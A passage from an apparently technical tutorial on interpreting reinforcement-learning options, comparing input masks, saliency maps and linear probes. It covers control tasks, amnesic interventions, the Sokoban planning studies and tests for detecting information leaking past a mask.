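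Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind and judged which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48.4% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35.5% chose the control agent. With the maps, the figures were 25.8% and 58.1%. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. But the experimenters knew what the agent relied on, so they could check that the maps were faithful as well as convincing.

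The same design would work for option masks. A tester could add a feature that reveals the correct action whenever "open the door" is running and contains random values at other times. If the option learned to rely on this hint, its action map should show this, and its mask would have to let the feature through. The feature's entry in the mask for "fetch the key" should close, provided the penalties reward closing useless entries. If it stayed open, or if a state-dependent mask passed the hint on through another feature's entry, the tester would know that the mask was misleading, because the right answer was fixed before training.

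## Masks compared with probes of the network's internal activity

Masks and saliency maps describe an option by its inputs. A probe examines the network's internal activity, so it can also test whether the network encodes facts that aren't inputs, such as the route the agent is about to take. Like a saliency map, it works on trained agents of any design.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether "open the door" represents the side of the grid on which the key started. The procedure is:

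1. Freeze the agent's weights, run it for many episodes, and record the activity $h$ of one hidden layer at every step on which the option runs.
2. Label each record "left" or "right".
3. Train a small classifier on the records. A linear probe computes a score $w_k^\top h$ for each label $k$, where $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and predicts the label with the highest score.
4. Measure its accuracy on new episodes, and compare this with always guessing the more common label.

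If the key started on the left in 70% of episodes, a probe that predicts its side with 70% accuracy does no better than always guessing left. A much higher accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers may still not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. The correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1, and a network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0, even though adding 2 to that score gives the correct answer.

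Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a similar gap in large robot policies that don't use options. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Linear probes recovered the newly named object accurately. But in simulation, the four robot policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. The instruction still had some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence lowered success on every set of tasks.

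Probe scores can also be nearly useless for comparing agents. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) probed four versions of an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

A network may contain information it has never needed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense was no help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the network started from random word vectors instead, the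 probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% (chance is 50%).

An option's network can carry information that the option doesn't need. In the key-and-door grid, a linear first layer with at least five units and random weights almost always preserves every feature whose mask entry is above 0, so a probe could recover the key's position from that layer before any training. The tester should therefore probe an untrained network with the same mask as well as the trained one.

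### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorizing the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe could only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

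| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorized most of its answers, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can succeed by memorizing. A control is more useful if it imitates the shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will help it recover the right answer. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well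 by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Interventions along the probe's direction

Control tasks test whether the probe found something in the network. To test whether the network uses it, one has to change it. A linear probe makes this possible because its weights $w$ define a direction in the layer's activity. The tester can remove that direction,

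$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

after which $w^\top h' = 0$ in every state, so this probe can no longer distinguish the states. Other directions may contain the same information, so the tester trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the removal until no linear probe does better than guessing.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to the language model BERT. A probe identified 12 parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so the loss came mainly from removing the part-of-speech information. Another probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction,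 which went from 94.0% to 94.2% accuracy.

These figures come from a setting where BERT can see the word it has to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Whether a network uses certain information can therefore depend on the situation, and an option might likewise use a feature in only some of its states.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

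Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to test whether an agent without options plans ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of what its actions do. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

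Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They labelled each fact with one of four directions or "never", which they could do only after the episode had ended. Each probe received the 32 numbers for one square, so it had just 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

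Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would overstate how well the probes work. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each label. In the last layer, these scores average 0.85 for the agent's moves and 0.87 for box pushes, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for probes that received the square's visible contents instead. One square reveals little about the rest of the board, so that baseline is weak. When both kinds of probe received a 3 by 3 patch, the memory probes still scored higher, with 0.90 against 0.46 for moves and 0.94 against 0.52 for pushes.

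The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were using the time to plan.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's route in two kinds of hand-made level. In one, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and in the other, it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.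 As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Memory layer | Long path, probe's vectors | Long path, random vectors | Long push, probe's vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent's route depends on the directions the probes found, especially those for its own path. The random vectors are an important control because they succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely.

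The results also show that decoding accuracy is a poor measure of influence. For box pushes, the probes' average F1 score was 0.87 in both the first and third layers, but interventions succeeded 56.2% of the time in one layer and 80.6% in the other. Part of that gap may come from the size of the added vectors, since Bush and colleagues found that interventions worked less well when the vectors were too small or too large.

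Adding a direction shows that the agent responds to it, but not necessarily that the agent normally relies on it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide evidence of reliance from another network of the same design. They could read its plans without probes, because individual channels of its memory represent future moves in particular directions. When they erased what 59 of these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing 37 of those 59, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the 37 channels that don't store plans.

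Channels and probes were also compared as ways to change the agent's next action. For box movements, they had similar success rates, 86.3% for channels and 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and probes 20.7%. So a direction that predicts behaviour well isn't necessarily the best one for controlling it.

Similar probes don't always pass the causal test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict which animal a language model would mention in the next sentence of a story. Swapping the relevant activity between prompts did not have the causal effect the paper requires of a plan, and it concludes that planning is unlikely in this case.

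The causal step is also harder to carry out. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the Sokoban question and a trained Sokoban agent, but no access to Bush and colleagues' paper or the web. The team recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings on average, and did better on the probing results than on the interventions. The models' training data may have included the paper, so this is not a clean replication.

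### Probes and options

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) present the closest work on something like options in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. A linear probe could then identify the location an expert was heading for, although the training data did not label it. They also trained a controller for each location, which steers the network there by changing its activity at a single layer. Running one controller for several steps and then switching to another resembles running options. In a later version, the system learned by itself what the controllers should do and when to switch.

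The probes worked well from the middle of the network to its last layer, but the controllers worked best near the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a destination into individual actions. A researcher who picks a layer for intervention by probe accuracy alone could therefore pick one that is too late.

These controllers have no masks, and the probes examined the network before any controller had changed it. No published study seems to have compared per-option masks with probes. How the tools relate therefore has to come from reasoning about what each one measures:

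| Tool | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask on raw features | The feature can enter the option | An exact zero stops the feature's current value from entering directly |
| Saliency map | Changing the feature changes an output in the tested states | The tested changes had no effect in those states |
| Probe | The layer contains information about the feature | This kind of probe couldn't recover the information |

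Unlike a mask's negative result, a linear probe's negative result is not a proof. The probe can miss information that is present in another form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. In studies of sentence structure, for example, a nonlinear probe recovered more information than comparable linear ones.

### Finding leaks

Probes are particularly useful when a shared memory or a state-dependent mask could pass a feature's information to a sub-policy even though the feature's mask weight is exactly zero. For example, if the mask for the sub-policy "open the door" gives the key's position a weight of zero, a tester can train a probe to recover that position from the sub-policy's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information reached the sub-policy despite the mask.

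A probe may decode the key's position from a feature that the mask lets through, such as the agent's own position just after it has picked up the key. Similarly, if the key and the door are on opposite sides of the grid in 90% of episodes, a probe can predict the key's side with 90% accuracy from the door's position alone, so that accuracy is no evidence of a leak. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word it is instead.

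The cleanest solution is to break the correlation by placing the key and the door independently and moving the agent to a random square after it picks up the key. The open features then predict the key's side correctly only half the time, so an accuracy clearly above 50% indicates a leak.

If the environment doesn't allow this, the tester can shuffle the key's recorded positions among states in which all the open features have the same values. A probe trained on the shuffled positions can use only those features. If a probe trained on the real positions does better, the option's activity contains information about the key beyond what the open features provide.

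A simpler baseline is a probe that receives the open features themselves. It should receive their original values because a state-dependent mask may encode the key's position in the masked values. If the probe received the masked values, the baseline would contain the same leak, and the comparison would hide it.

If a leak is confirmed, the zero in the mask can't support the claim that the option has no access to the key's position. The option might still not act on that information.

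### When the three tools disagree

Suppose the option "open the door" has the mask (1, 0.8, 1, 1, 0), which lets through the key's position. This feature still gives the key's starting position after the agent has picked up the key. While the agent holds the key, the feature's saliency is near zero for the option's actions, termination and value, but a linear probe recovers the feature almost perfectly from the option's hidden layer.

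The three results are consistent. The mask lets the key's position into the option, the probe finds it in the hidden layer, and the saliency map shows that changing it has little effect in the tested states. The probe adds little to the mask, since a hidden layer with random weights would probably have preserved the key's position too. The mask and the probe don't establish that the option relies on the key's position, though it may still do so in states the saliency map didn't cover.

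Two different options would produce these results. The first never uses the key's position, and its mask entry may be open only because of a diversity penalty. The second goes to the door if the agent has the key, but goes back for the key if the option started too early. With $x_i$ for the masked features, in the usual order, their preferences for moving right could be:

- First option: $2(x_4 - x_1)$ in every state.
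- Second option: $2(x_4 - x_1)$ with the key, and $2(x_2/0.8 - x_1)$ without it.

Suppose the agent is at 0.2, the key starts at 0.7 and the door is at 0.9. The tester changes the hidden activity along the probe's direction so that the probe's reading of the key's position drops from 0.7 to 0.1, and changes nothing else.

| State | First option, before and after | Second option, before and after |
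|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the key | 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.4 and 1.4 |
| Agent lacks the key | 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.0 and −0.2 |

Without the key, the second option turns from right to left, so it does use the key's position. The saliency map did not show this because it covered only states in which the agent had the key.

As with the Pong agent, near-zero saliency could also mean that the option steers by a remembered copy of the key's position.

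The deciding test therefore has to change the hidden activity at a layer after the network combines the memory's contents with the current input. The tester takes recorded states both with and without the key, and replaces the activity along the probe's direction with activity from a state where the key started elsewhere. Further probes can find other directions that contain the same information, and the tester replaces the activity along those too. As in the tests on masks, the tester keeps the same option running and checks each output separately. The tester then compares the effect on each output with that of equally large changes in random directions.

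If none of the outputs changes more than in the random control, the option probably receives the key's position but does not use it. If the outputs change only when the agent lacks the key, the position matters only when the option has started too early. If they change while the agent holds the key, even though changing the input had no effect, the option is probably using a stored copy of the position.
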